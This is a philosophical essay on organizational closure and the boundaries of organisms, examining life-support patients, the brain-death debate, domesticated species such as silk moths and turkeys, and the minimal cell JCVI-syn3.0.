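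A defender could reply that a current of air is a process and not a constraint. Montévil and Mossio argue something similar about the heart, which seems to break their definition because it gives energy to the blood, and a constraint isn't supposed to give anything up. They answer that the heart, taken as a region of space, includes processes such as the movement of the blood, and that the constraint itself is the heart's architecture, which channels chemical energy into motion. This is reasonable, but it also helps the critics, since Montévil and Mossio had to redescribe the heart to make it fit their definition.

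Another of the critics' examples concerns direct dependence. Some enzymes become active only when the molecule they work on binds to them and changes their shape. If that molecule comes from outside the cell, so does the last contribution to the enzyme's active shape. The enzyme then seems not to depend directly on anything in the cell and so, oddly, to have no function there. Dropping the requirement of directness would let in too much, because any feature of the surroundings that the cell helps to maintain could then count as part of the cell, provided that it benefits the cell through some long chain of effects. Montévil and Mossio can answer the enzyme example, because they require direct dependence for only one relevant aspect of a constraint, and the number of copies of the enzyme depends directly on the cell's messenger RNA, but someone still has to choose which aspects to consider.

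The objection is stronger against counting constraints than against the dependences themselves. Grouping and splitting change the number of constraints and any ratio or density based on it, but they cannot make Q maintain H if Q has no effect on H. An experiment could settle whether P would run short without R. A sensible precaution is to use the most detailed description in which experimenters can alter each part separately. Once investigators have fixed the parts, their relevant aspects and the timescales, the boundary is largely a matter of fact, but there is no single natural list of these.

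Even so, closure might be too common to be interesting. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that organizational theories find functions where there are none, and that three attempts to prevent this fail. One of his examples is a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. Knocking out scientists helps the leak persist, but nobody would call that the leak's function. Another example is panic disorder, in which each attack makes a person more nervous and further attacks more likely. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, similarly objects to theories of self-production because non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction makes its own catalyst, already have the defining features.

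The gas leak does not meet the 2015 definition. The gas stops people from mending the hole, but it plays no part in producing the hole. The loop of attacks and nervousness in panic disorder doesn't qualify either, because it belongs to a body that is closed as a whole, and only the whole counts. Autocatalysis is a harder case, because the toy chemistry of Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas, in which SU and STU help to make each other, is closed by the 2015 definition, yet no one would call it alive. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, though they regard simpler kinds of self-determination, in self-organizing physical systems, as an open controversy. They may be right about what exists in nature, but the 2015 definition doesn't rule out closure outside biology.

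Garson's objection challenges the boundary's importance more than the boundary itself. A closed chemistry has definite members even if it is very simple. But if simple chemistries can be closed, closure is not enough to show that something is alive. Montévil and Mossio accept this, and write that every organism is closed but not every closed system is an organism.

A defender can also treat closure as a framework for building models, rather than as a definition that counterexamples might refute. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A framework meant to cover every living thing will therefore be imprecise, and on this view it should be judged by whether it helps researchers design and interpret experiments. Researchers have used it to model how mammary cells organize themselves into tissue in a three-dimensional culture.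 Their model has five interacting layers of constraints, including mechanical forces and the supply of nutrients, and experimenters can add or remove constraints to see what each one does.

If closure is a modelling framework, the system's boundary depends partly on the question. A red blood cell is a stable constraint for someone studying the reactions inside it but part of the flow for someone studying circulation, so two researchers could draw different boundaries without either being wrong. Montévil and Mossio partly support this view when they describe their account as a basis on which others might develop models. But they also describe closure as a kind of causation at work in organisms, which is a claim about the organisms themselves. If closure is only a framework, the case against premise 2 survives in a weaker form. "This patient is closed" would become "a model with closure fits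 this patient", and the comparison with machines would be fair only if researchers chose parts and timescales the same way for both.

### Structures that an organism brings in

Sometimes the organism itself makes an outside structure part of its life. Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Life*, gives the example of water boatmen, insects that breathe underwater by trapping air bubbles with tiny hairs on the abdomen. Breathing lowers the oxygen pressure in the bubble, and more oxygen enters from the water, so a bubble could last indefinitely. Di Paolo suggests that the bubble is so closely tied to the insect's vital functions that one might call the living system itself extended.

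Di Paolo defines closure in terms of processes rather than constraints, but his definition gives a similar two-way test. He also requires precariousness, which means that each process would run down without the network. This excludes some self-sustaining patterns in cellular automata, because the rules that generate the patterns do not depend on them.

The bubble seems to pass this test. It supports the insect's breathing, while the hairs hold it in place and the breathing helps refill it. It also differs from H in that the insect, not a technician, regulates its use. Di Paolo considers this kind of regulation essential to agency, but he does not think it makes everything an organism uses part of the organism. A regulated exchange helps make up a new system only if it belongs to a closed and precarious network. He admits that this distinction may be hard to apply in practice and leaves open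 how to tell a tool from an organ.

Other writers disagree about whether living things extend in this way. Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, argue that the extended view misreads the theory of autopoiesis, and they define living beings as physically cohesive bodies. By this definition, the bubble would not be part of the insect's body, because air barely resists being pulled apart. *The necessity of extended autopoiesis* (2019) argues instead that an organism is a network of processes reaching beyond its body, and that the body is a biological solution to the problem of keeping the organism distinct from its surroundings.

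Much of this dispute is about what to call the organism. A body and a network of dependences can have different boundaries, and closure concerns the network. The network can extend beyond the skin, but only to things the system helps to maintain in return. A tomato plant may lean on its stake, but it does nothing to stop the stake from rotting, so the stake is outside the plant on either view.

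## Patients on life support

Each life-support machine does a job that an organ would normally do, but none of them builds or renews the patient's tissues. They are like a stake that holds up a tomato plant's stem while the plant does the rest. Whether a patient on a machine still has closure therefore depends on what the patient's own organs still do for one another.

### Five machines

In a healthy adult at rest, nerve centers in the brainstem signal to the diaphragm about 12 to 20 times a minute, and the diaphragm draws air into the lungs. A ventilator replaces both the signal and the muscle by pushing air in through a tube. The lungs still have to get the oxygen into the blood. It crosses the walls of millions of tiny air sacs, which would collapse without surfactant, a substance that lowers the surface tension of the fluid lining them. Half of any batch of surfactant is gone within 5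 to 10 hours, so cells in the air sacs have to keep making more, which they can do only while the blood brings them oxygen. Surfactant therefore helps to maintain the cells that make it, through the oxygen that the heart and blood vessels carry to them. A ventilator connected to a corpse would move air in and out of the lungs but would not restart this cycle.

Some people have relied on breathing machines for most of their lives. Paul Alexander, an American lawyer, caught polio in 1952, when he was six, and used an iron lung until he died in 2024. An iron lung encloses the body up to the neck and expands the chest by lowering the air pressure around it. Alexander learned to gulp air so that he could leave the machine for hours at a time.

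Dialysis does part of the kidneys' work. A machine pumps blood past a thin membrane, and wastes and excess water pass through into a fluid on the other side. A common schedule is three sessions of about four hours, or 12 of the week's 168 hours. Kidneys also release erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Dialysis does not replace this hormone, so many patients take a manufactured version. The drug only gives the signal, and the marrow still has to make the cells. Some people have lived on dialysis for more than forty years.

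Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, takes over from the lungs. A pump draws blood out of a large vein and through a device that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. If the blood goes back into a vein, the patient's heart still has to pump it around the body, but if it goes back into an artery, the machine does much of the heart's work as well. Doctors usually use ECMO for days or weeks, and occasionally for many months. Even when the heart and lungs are doing very little, the patient's own red cells carry the oxygen and the tissues use it.

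A total artificial heart replaces the two lower chambers of the heart, which do most of the pumping. One Italian patient lived with such a device for almost four years. The natural heart's upper chambers also release a hormone that acts on the kidneys and blood vessels, but the device makes no hormones. The device also doesn't renew the blood it pumps, since the marrow makes the blood cells and the liver makes the clotting proteins.

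People whose intestines cannot absorb enough food can receive nutrition through a vein, often overnight at home, and some have done so for more than thirty years. The solution contains sugar, fats, amino acids, salts and vitamins. Providing these nutrients is supply, while bypassing the gut is substitution. The nutrients are mostly building material, and the body still has to assemble its own proteins from the amino acids, including the enzymes that do the assembling.

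Some patients in intensive care need several of these machines at once. But none of the five prevents the marrow from making red cells, which wear out after about four months, or the red cells from carrying oxygen to the marrow:

bone marrow → red blood cells → bone marrow

Strictly applied, the 2015 definition would also require counting the enzymes that let the marrow use the oxygen, but the body makes those too. This loop remains when the machines are left out of the account.

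It is harder to say how much of a body machines could replace before closure was lost. In *You Only Die Once*, the neurologist Shewmon (2012) points out that the heart, lungs, gut and kidneys are replaceable, but admits he doesn't know how much of a body could become artificial before it stopped being an organism. Under the 2015 definition, replacing organs shrinks the closed set, and closure is lost only when the remaining parts no longer maintain one another. This is only a partial answer, because a small closed set may not amount to a human organism. A single skin cell in a dish is closed too.

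### A conscious person who cannot breathe unaided

A person with an injury high in the spinal cord is the clearest case of an organism that needs a machine. The nerves to the diaphragm leave the cord in the neck, and an injury above them stops the brainstem's signals from reaching the diaphragm. The person can be fully awake but unable to breathe. The actor Christopher Reeve suffered such an injury in a riding accident in 1995. He lived for nine more years, on a ventilator for most of that time, and directed films and campaigned for paralysis research.

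Reeve's organs went on maintaining one another, although he depended on a machine and on people who cared for him day and night. It would be absurd to say that his body had become a collection of separate organs. His case is enough for the counterexample argument without the more difficult cases that follow.

### What prolonged support showed about brain death

The difficult cases are people whose brains have permanently stopped working while a ventilator keeps air moving through their lungs. To diagnose brain death, doctors identify the injury and rule out other explanations such as drugs or extreme cold. They then check that the person does not respond, has no brainstem reflexes and makes no effort to breathe. In most countries, someone who meets these criteria is legally dead, but scholars have argued for decades about whether the body is still a living organism.

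The standard argument that brain-dead patients on life support are no longer living organisms dates from around 1980. A US presidential commission argued in 1981 that a body dies when it no longer forms an integrated whole, and that only the brain can direct the entire organism. The neurologist Julius Korein had predicted in 1978 that after the brain died the heart would stop whatever doctors did, usually within 48 hours.

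Shewmon tested this prediction in 1998 by collecting reports of bodies that had lasted longer. Joffe, Khaira and de Caen (2021) give his counts in *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*: 161 cases lasting at least a week, 67 lasting two weeks, 32 lasting four weeks, 15 lasting two months and 7 lasting more than six months. The longest known case is a boy called TK in the literature. Meningitis destroyed his brain when he was four. His family cared for him, mostly at home, with a ventilator and tube feeding, and his heart stopped when he was 24. At autopsy, pathologists found no identifiable nerve tissue inside the skull.

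These cases are unusual. In a study from Taiwan, the hearts of 97 percent of 73 patients stopped within a week despite full cardiovascular support. Shewmon replies that the other 3 percent are what matter, and that hospitals seldom try to support such a body for more than a couple of days. He also found that younger patients survived longer, as did those whose injury was confined to the brain. This suggests that many early collapses come from damage to other organs, for example from a cardiac arrest. Some specialists in neurological intensive care suspected that Shewmon's long survivors were misdiagnosed, but the autopsy seems to rule that out, at least for TK. Shewmon's series can't show how often a body could survive without a working brain, because the cases weren't a random sample. But Korein had said that the heart would inevitably stop within days, and TK's case is enough to refute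 that.

In a 2001 paper, Shewmon listed what the bodies of brain-dead patients on ventilators can do. They keep thousands of substances in the blood within working limits, break down and recycle cellular waste, balance their energy stores, heal wounds and develop a fever in response to infection. They stay warm under blankets, though cooler than normal. Children have grown in proportion and gone through puberty, and pregnant women have carried a fetus until it could survive outside the womb. Some patients also became easier to look after, because doctors could withdraw blood pressure drugs and the gut began to move food along again.

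Critics objected that wound healing is local, and Shewmon was willing to drop it from the list. His first test of whether something is an organism requires only one property that belongs to the whole and arises from the interaction of its parts. That test seems too easy to pass. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* points out that Shewmon himself noticed a society might pass it. His second test is that a body must be alive if it needs less technical help than a similar living body. Some bodies without brain function needed only a ventilator, tube feeding, a few drugs and good nursing, while patients dying of multiple organ failure need far more and are plainly alive. The test has to be restricted to *similar* bodies because otherwise a hammer, which needs no help, would count as alive.

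Closure requires parts that maintain one another, which is more specific than a property of the whole. Some items on the list meet this requirement, including the hormonal control of blood pressure. When pressure falls, the kidneys release an enzyme called renin, which acts on a protein made by the liver. A second enzyme, found mainly in the lungs, turns the product into a hormone that narrows the blood vessels and prompts the adrenal glands to make the kidneys retain salt and water. The resulting rise in pressure maintains the blood flow that the kidneys, liver, lungs and adrenal glands need to survive. The brain can influence this system but is not needed for it to work.

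In a body like TK's, the marrow renews the blood cells, the liver renews the blood's proteins, the kidneys adjust its salts, and all three depend on the blood that results. This counts against comparisons that defenders of the brain-death standard have used. Shewmon quotes Eelco Wijdicks and James Bernat as calling such a body "a magnificent cell culture", and Joseph Masdeu as likening it to an amputated finger with fluid pumped through it. The cells in the finger maintain themselves, but the finger does nothing to renew the fluid.

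### Whether the ventilator holds the body together

The 1981 commission wrote that a ventilator can mask death. On this view, the organs are still alive, but only the machine makes them work together. The philosopher Melissa Moschella has also doubted that the body's continuing functions show that it is a whole organism rather than a group of organs coordinated by external causes.

Joffe and colleagues reply that the ventilator blows air into the airways and the organism does everything else. They grant that the heart would soon stop without the ventilator. But it would also stop without the liver, or without control of the blood's acidity, and nobody infers that the liver alone makes the heart beat. This reply is surely right about the physiology. A machine that pushes air in and out at a set rate contains no information about salt, sugar or infection, so it can hardly coordinate the kidneys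 with the adrenal glands.

The better defense of treating brain death as death is that coordination is not enough to make a body a living organism. The biologist Maureen Condic distinguishes coordination, in which a signal produces a common response in many cells, from integration, in which the body combines information from many parts and responds in a way that suits its overall condition. She thinks only coordination remains after brain death. Moschella (2017), in *Complexity of defining death*, relies on this distinction and argues that an organism can die while biological life continues in what remains. She accepts that part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, may still regulate the body's salt and water, but considers this compatible with her view.

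The control of blood pressure may be more than coordination in Condic's sense, since it responds to the volume and saltiness of the blood throughout the body. But even if she is right and the body is no longer an organism, it could still be closed, because the 2015 definition does not require any part to gather information about the rest.

In *Death, unity, and the brain*, Oderberg (2019) disagrees with Condic. He denies that the brain integrates the body and holds that only decomposition is a sure sign of death. Decomposition also matters for closure, because a body's proteins and membranes break down constantly. If a body at normal temperature goes for years without decomposing, something must be replacing them. In TK's case, the ventilator and feeding tube did not replace these proteins and membranes.

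Shewmon goes further and argues that no technology could ever replace the integration that makes a body alive in the first place, though doctors can replace integration that merely sustains life. He writes that future intensive care could not prevent decay unless the body's own life processes opposed it. That prediction seems too strong. Technicians could conceivably replace every molecule as it wears out, like the outside helper who rebuilds all three enzymes in the droplet. The body's structure might then last indefinitely, but its parts would no longer be maintaining one another, so Shewmon would still be right that it wasn't alive.

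### The comparison with spinal injury

Shewmon writes that comparing brain death with a high spinal injury is what changed his own mind, in 1992. Joffe and colleagues set the comparison out as a formal argument. Slightly simplified, it goes:

1. A person on a ventilator whose body has lost its connection with the brain, for example through a high spinal injury, is a severely disabled organism functioning as a whole.
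2. The body is affected in the same way whether the brain stops working or loses its connection with the body, provided that the vagus nerve is also out of action.
3. Therefore a person whose brain has stopped working is also a severely disabled organism functioning as a whole.

The first premise describes people like Reeve and is hard to reject. The second is a claim about physiology, and it needs some care because of the vagus nerve. This nerve runs from the brainstem to the heart and gut without passing through the spinal cord, so a spinal injury leaves it intact. Shewmon answers that doctors sometimes block the nerve's effects with atropine in patients with spinal injuries, and their bodies still function as a whole. He also cites rare, extreme cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and cuts off nearly all communication between brain and body.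 Doctors can mistake the result for brain death.

Another difference is that a brain that has lost its nerve connections can still release hormones into the blood, while one that has stopped working may not. In most studies, two-thirds to three-quarters of patients diagnosed as brain-dead don't make enough of the hormone that stops the kidneys from losing too much water. Doctors can give these patients the hormone as a drug, and the rest don't need it. Joffe and colleagues overstate the case when they call the bodily effects of the two conditions "necessarily identical". The effects are similar enough for the argument if hormone treatment can replace what is missing, as it apparently can.

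The similarity also explains why these bodies are so unstable at first. When the spinal cord suddenly loses its connection with the brain, the part below the injury shuts down for days or weeks. Blood pressure falls and the patient needs drugs and intensive care. The cord then recovers some control of its own, and care becomes easier. Shewmon compared the two conditions in detail and found that, apart from hormones and the vagus nerve, their bodily effects were nearly the same and changed in the same way over time. Conscious patients with spinal injuries are clearly alive and go through much the same crisis, so early collapse after brain death need not mean that the body has lost its integrating organ.

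Moschella objects to the step from the premises to the conclusion. She holds that a human body is still an organism if it keeps the physical basis for controlling its breathing and circulation, or the physical basis for sentience. A person with a spinal injury has a working brain and so has both, although the injury prevents the first from taking effect. On her account, a body has neither after brain death, so the two bodies could be exactly alike below the neck and only the one with the spinal injury would be a living organism.

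This objection works against the argument as it stands. The first premise is that the person with the spinal injury is an organism, but no reason is given, and if the reason is the brain's capacity for consciousness, the conclusion does not follow. Shewmon can reply that the 1981 case for the brain-death standard was about bodily integration, which the objection no longer relies on. But that only shows that Moschella has a different reason for the standard, and it may still be a good one.

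Her objection doesn't apply, though, if the comparison is about closure. If the organs below the neck maintain one another in the injured person without nerve signals from the brain, they can also do so after the brain has stopped working, as long as drugs replace any missing hormones they need. Only the person with the spinal injury is conscious, which matters enormously in other respects, but closure doesn't require consciousness.

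### From integration to an organism's work

By 2008 some defenders of the brain-death standard had given up on integration. The President's Council on Bioethics (2008), in *Controversies in the Determination of Death*, reprinted most of Shewmon's list. It conceded that if being alive only requires a whole that is more than the sum of its parts, it is difficult to deny that such a body can be alive. It proposed instead that a living organism is one that can still do its "fundamental vital work", which is to preserve itself through need-driven exchange with its surroundings. This takes three capacities:

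1. openness to stimuli and signals from the environment;
2. the ability to act on the world to get what the organism needs;
3. a basic felt need, not necessarily conscious, that drives it to do so.

The Council treats both the drive to breathe and consciousness as signs of all three. It therefore counts a person with a high spinal injury as alive even though the breathing muscles no longer respond.

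Joffe and colleagues raise three objections. First, a "felt need" in something without consciousness is not a scientific idea and amounts to reintroducing the soul. Second, the definition ignores work directed inward, such as growth and self-repair, so it would imply that a fetus and a conscious but totally paralyzed person are dead. The fetus is a serious problem for the definition, but the paralyzed person is less of one, because someone who can see and hear is open to the world in the Council's sense. Third, a body without brain function passes the test anyway, because it forms clots around the tubes that enter it, absorbs nutrients selectively and gets rid of waste.

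The strength of the third objection depends on what counts as acting on the world. Absorbing food from a tube is an exchange with the surroundings, but it falls short of seeking food. The Council's definition resembles the conditions for agency more than closure, because it is about how an organism regulates its dealings with its environment according to its needs. The Council and Shewmon could agree about which parts of the body maintain one another and still disagree about whether the body is alive.

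Omelianchuk defends the Council's approach in *Brain Death as the End of a Human Organism*. He describes an organism as a self-moving whole with a second-order capacity to move itself toward ends typical of its species. A second-order capacity is a capacity to have a capacity. People who are very cold or have overdosed on barbiturates may be temporarily unable to move or respond, but they still have the second-order capacity because they can regain the ability.

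This helps with a puzzle that Shewmon poses. Suppose doctors gave a patient an anesthetic deep enough to suppress all brain function for two days and then let it wear off. If the brain held the body together, the patient should have died and come back to life, or at least have begun to disintegrate. Nobody believes this would happen. On Omelianchuk's account, the patient keeps the second-order capacity throughout and so never dies. But this is no longer the claim that the brain holds the body together at each moment. Critics also ask why a brain injury that permanently rules out consciousness should only block the capacity in someone who still breathes but destroy it in someone who does not.

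Omelianchuk thinks that an organism must keep taking in new material and discarding the old to survive, but he denies that this is enough to make something an organism. He could therefore accept that a body without brain function is closed and still say that the human organism has died. He also notes that Bernat's position changed. In 1981 Bernat and his colleagues defined death by the loss of activities that depend on the integration of the body's subsystems. In 2014 Bernat wrote that the strongest justification for the brain-death concept was the end of the organism as a whole, rather than integration. In later work, Bernat and Andrew Huang pick out the brain's control of consciousness and breathing as the function that makes a human being one organism.

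### One body and several concepts of organism

These writers agree on much of the physiology, so part of the dispute must be about what "organism" means, a word biologists use in several ways. A physiologist may mean a system that keeps its internal conditions stable. An immunologist may mean whatever a single immune system tolerates and defends. An evolutionary biologist may mean a unit that natural selection acts on, whose parts cooperate to reproduce and have little conflict. A body like TK's seems to meet the first two descriptions, but it is unclear whether it meets the third. Moschella has also argued that an organism must have a "master part" that controls all the others, and by that definition the body is not one. Some philosophers of biology conclude that there is no single correct answer to whether a brain-dead person is alive, at least if death means the end of an organism.

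This pluralism is convincing about the word, but once someone has said which concept they are using, whether the body fits it is a question of fact. Closure is one such concept, and the evidence suggests that bodies that survive for months without brain function are closed. The evidence is weaker for a body that collapses within a day, because its organs may no longer be sustaining one another. Shewmon himself thinks that some brain-dead bodies have lost their unity because many organs were damaged at once.

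In recent work, Daniel Sulmasy and Christopher DeCock argue that self-integration comes in degrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*. They hold that below some threshold, a body that depends on medical care or technology for its unity has lost its biological life. Their view is the nearest medical counterpart to the claim that outside maintenance rules out closure, but it is more plausible because it doesn't treat all dependence alike.

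The threshold is hard to place. It can't be the number of machines a patient needs, since a conscious person may need a ventilator, dialysis and intravenous feeding, while TK needed only a ventilator and a feeding tube. The threshold has to concern whether the body depends on outside support for its *unity*, which again raises the question of what the body's own parts are doing.

A 2025 British code of practice bases all determinations of death on the brain, and a European group reported similar support for a single brain-based definition in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*. Papers by Omelianchuk (2025) and Lewis and colleagues (2026) are part of a debate over whether loss of brain function must be irreversible or only permanent, meaning that it will not return by itself and nobody will restore it. Closure doesn't depend on the answer, since a body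 can be closed one month and not the next.

### Patients and agents

Even a person who is undoubtedly alive and organizationally closed is not the agent of everything that keeps them alive. In Barandiaran and Almendros's nursing example, the person in the bed is, with respect to the nurse's care, "a patient in a hospital, not an agent". The two authors use "patient" partly in its old sense of someone to whom things happen. Being a patient in one exchange doesn't make the person's body any less closed, or stop them from being an agent in other exchanges.

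Barandiaran and Almendros also think that agency can arise at more than one level. A bacterium's agency rests on its metabolism, while a person's also rests on a network of habits, which sustain one another through use and give the person goals beyond staying alive. Paralysis removes many ways of acting on those goals, but it need not remove the goals or the ability to pursue them by speaking. A body without brain function has lost this network of habits. It may still regulate its exchanges with its surroundings in small ways, for instance by absorbing more of a mineral when it is short of it. Whether that amounts to a very limited sort of agency is open to argument, but the body's closure does not depend on the answer.

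Shewmon's example of a brain kept alive in a vat is the reverse case, in which agency remains but the whole body's closure is lost. The brain is conscious and could presumably form intentions, and Shewmon counts it as a living human being with the vat as its artificial body. But the vat does nearly all the work the rest of the body used to do, and the brain does nothing to maintain the vat. The brain's own cells and blood vessels might still form a closed set, though a much smaller one than before.

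A ventilator's breaths keep a person alive, but they are not something the person does. Asking a nurse to change the settings is an action by the person, but it doesn't make the next breath one.

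## Domesticated and laboratory-bred organisms

Most patients on life support once lived without machines, whereas a domestic silk moth has depended on people since it hatched, as its ancestors did for thousands of generations. Some domesticated organisms also need help to reproduce, a kind of dependence that life support doesn't involve.

### What counts as domestic

Biologists disagree about what domestication is. In 2015 the archaeologist Melinda Zeder defined it as a relationship lasting many generations in which one organism gains significant influence over another's reproduction and care, to get a more predictable supply of a resource. The other organism also benefits, compared with its relatives outside the relationship. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, describes a similar mutualism but requires one species to control the other's fitness, meaning its success in surviving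 and reproducing. His definition explicitly includes farming insects.

Human control is an awkward test of domestication, because many animals that people call domestic, including about four-fifths of the world's dogs, live outside direct human control (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025). In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord and colleagues define domestication as evolution in response to human-made surroundings. In their view, a population is domestic only if it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. *Sheep and wheat domestication in southwest Asia* also mentions reliance on humans but describes it as growing over time, whereas Lord and colleagues deny that one domestic population can be more domestic than another.

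*Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines domestication most broadly, as any change in a population's heritable traits that results from interactions with humans. This includes garden weeds and birds that have evolved to live near people, and Spengler and colleagues expect it to cover most life on Earth before long.

| Definition | Horses | Bed bugs | Fungus farmed by ants |
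|---|---|---|---|
| Purugganan: one species controls another's fitness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lord and colleagues: cannot persist outside human-made surroundings | No | Probably | No |
| Spengler and colleagues: heritable change from interactions with humans | Yes | Yes | No |

Brookshire (2025) reports that the definition from Lord and colleagues started a big debate among scientists. The definitions also differ on dingoes, which descend from domestic dogs but evolved to live without people. Lord and colleagues think such a population is no longer domestic, while Spengler and colleagues count feral populations as domesticated because evolution does not run backward.

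All of these definitions are about populations. Spengler and colleagues stress that a single plant is domesticated only as a member of a domesticated population. Whether the plant's own parts maintain one another is a separate question that none of the definitions covers.

Lord and colleagues also distinguish domestic populations, which sustain themselves around people, from captive ones, which need continual direct care. By that standard, silk moths and commercial turkeys may be more captive than domestic. They are better tests of the repair argument than street dogs because people do more for them.

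### Four species that depend on people

People in China began breeding the silk moth at least 5,000 years ago. Farmers keep the caterpillars on trays and bring them fresh mulberry leaves. Over about four weeks, a caterpillar sheds its skin four times, grows to thousands of times its original weight and spins a cocoon from a single thread, often hundreds of meters long. Inside, it breaks down much of its body and builds a moth. The adult cannot fly, but it can mate without help if a partner is nearby. Farmers kill most of the insects in the cocoon to keep the thread whole, and save only some for breeding. The caterpillars would do badly on a wild tree because they are pale and easy to see, cling weakly to branches and hardly move in search of food. There are no known wild populations.

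Maize descends from teosinte, a Mexican grass whose ripe seeds drop off separately in hard cases. An ear of maize holds hundreds of bare kernels tightly on the cob, inside a husk, until somebody removes and plants them. Farmers also weed and fertilize the field, but the plant makes its own sugar from sunlight and builds its own roots and leaves. The wind carries its pollen, and each successful grain grows a tube down a strand of silk to a future kernel. If nobody harvests the field, a fallen ear can sprout a dense clump of seedlings that compete for light and water. Some maize comes up the next year as a weed in other crops, but it seldom lasts much longer without people.

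The Cavendish banana, the usual supermarket variety, has three sets of chromosomes instead of two, which cannot pair evenly when the plant makes sex cells. It therefore almost never produces seeds, and its fruit develops without fertilization. Growers instead plant side shoots, called suckers, or plantlets raised in a laboratory. The banana's "trunk" is a roll of leaf bases that fruits once and dies, but the underground stem sends up suckers to replace it, so an abandoned clump in a warm, wet place can persist for years. But the clump spreads very slowly, and its shoots are almost genetically identical, so a disease that kills one can kill them all. In the mid-twentieth century a soil fungus ruined plantations of an earlier export variety, the Gros Michel, and growers switched to the Cavendish. Another strain of the fungus now attacks the Cavendish.

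Breeders selected the broad-breasted turkey for breast meat until the males became too heavy and awkward to mate reliably. Workers now collect semen and inseminate the hens, and machines keep the eggs warm. A hen can store living sperm for weeks in tiny tubes in her reproductive tract. She builds the eggs, and each embryo builds itself into a chick in about 28 days. Farmers also ration the food of breeding males to limit their weight. Lord and colleagues describe a similar problem in chickens bred for meat, which reproduce poorly unless farmers manage their feed closely. Rationing partly substitutes for the bird's own control of its appetite, so the turkey is the closest of the four cases to a patient on a machine. If the workers left, turkeys that could find food and water might live for a while but would probably leave few or no chicks.

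In these cases, people mostly help with reproduction, dispersal and protection, although the animals also need feeding. People do not replace the turkey's liver or the maize plant's leaves, and the turkey's organs still maintain one another, as a ventilated patient's do. Each individual is therefore closed under the 2015 definition. Without this help, the individual may die sooner, but often the main loss is that it leaves no descendants.

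An individual's closure and the continuation of its lineage can each occur without the other. A mule is closed but almost never has offspring, and a bull whose semen has been frozen can father calves decades after it has died and lost its closure.

### Functions that span generations

Under the 2009 version of the organizational account of functions, a part has a function only if it helps maintain the organization that produces it. A turkey's semen does nothing to keep the turkey alive, so it is hard to explain how semen has a function. One proposed solution was to use two definitions of function, one for parts that maintain the individual and another for parts that serve reproduction.

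Saborido, Mossio and Moreno argued in 2011 that one definition is enough, because the organization that a part helps to maintain can last longer than a single body. A parent produces offspring with the same kind of organization, so parent and offspring can count as stages of one longer-lasting system. That system produces semen, which helps it to continue.

A lineage reproduced by farmers seems to fit this account if the organisms still do part of the work of reproduction. Technicians inseminate turkeys, but the birds still make the sperm and eggs. To multiply bananas in a laboratory, technicians cut out a growing tip and give it sugar and hormones, and the tip produces the new plants. But a trait can lose its function if farmers take over everything it did. Male turkeys still fan their tails at hens, but in a flock that relies on artificial insemination the display no longer helps to produce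 chicks.

A lineage is less clearly closed by the 2015 definition. A turkey hen helps to produce her chicks, but they do nothing to maintain her, so later generations depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Montévil and Mossio count replacement as a kind of maintenance, so one could argue that new turkeys replace old ones as new enzymes replace old ones in a cell. But a cell replaces its enzymes a few at a time while the rest of the cell persists, and nothing similar persists around successive generations of turkeys. A lineage may therefore maintain itself in the 2011 sense without being closed in the 2015 sense.

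### A cell with very few genes

The bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 is partly designed and depends heavily on what it is supplied with. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made its predecessor, JCVI-syn1.0, in 2010. They synthesized a copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides* and put it into a living cell stripped of its own genome (Holm 2012, *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*). By 2016 they had cut the genome roughly in half to make JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes, fewer than any known natural organism that can grow by itself in the laboratory. A version designed from existing biological knowledge had failed, so they had to find out by experiment which genes the cell could lose. They still didn't know what 149 of the remaining genes did.

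The cell cannot make most of its own building blocks, so it grows in a broth that provides amino acids, vitamins, fats and ingredients for DNA. There it divides about every three hours. Its ribosomes build its enzymes and the proteins for new ribosomes, and the enzymes help to copy its genes and extend its membrane. These parts depend on one another, so the cell is closed by the 2015 definition. It would soon die without the broth, which supplies materials but does not build the cell's enzymes or ribosomes.

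The cell can also change in ways that nobody designed. In 2023, biologists at Indiana University reported that a minimal cell of this type evolved in the laboratory for about 2,000 generations and regained the fitness it had lost when genes were removed.

### Whether made organisms have interests

Philosophers have used synthetic biology to ask whether an organism that people make can have interests of its own. An interest in this sense doesn't require awareness. For example, sunlight is good for a cherry tree even though the tree can't want it.

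The philosopher Gary Varner bases such interests on natural selection. He holds that an organism has an interest in whatever helps its parts perform their biological functions, and that a part's function is what made it adaptive for the organism's ancestors. Holm objects with the imaginary example of Arto, a cell built from nonliving chemicals that survives and reproduces in a dish. If Arto's membrane were damaged and no longer controlled what enters and leaves, Varner would have to say that nothing had gone wrong for Arto, because natural selection never shaped the membrane. Holm instead proposes that a non-sentient organism has an interest in something if and only if it contributes to the organism's self-maintenance. Under this definition, Arto has an interest in a working membrane regardless of how Arto originated.

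Holm's definition also handles organisms bred to have harmful traits. Laboratory "oncomice" carry a gene selected because it causes cancer. On Holm's account, the gene isn't supposed to cause cancer, because that doesn't help the mouse maintain itself. If selection determined what a part is supposed to do, the gene would be supposed to cause cancer, even though cancer is bad for the mouse.

The drawback is that flames also maintain themselves. Holm considers excluding them, as the 2009 account of functions does, but prefers to accept that they have interests. He adds that this would not show that anyone has a duty to consider them. He also allows that complex robots might one day maintain themselves, so the claim that artifacts have no interests of their own could stop being true.

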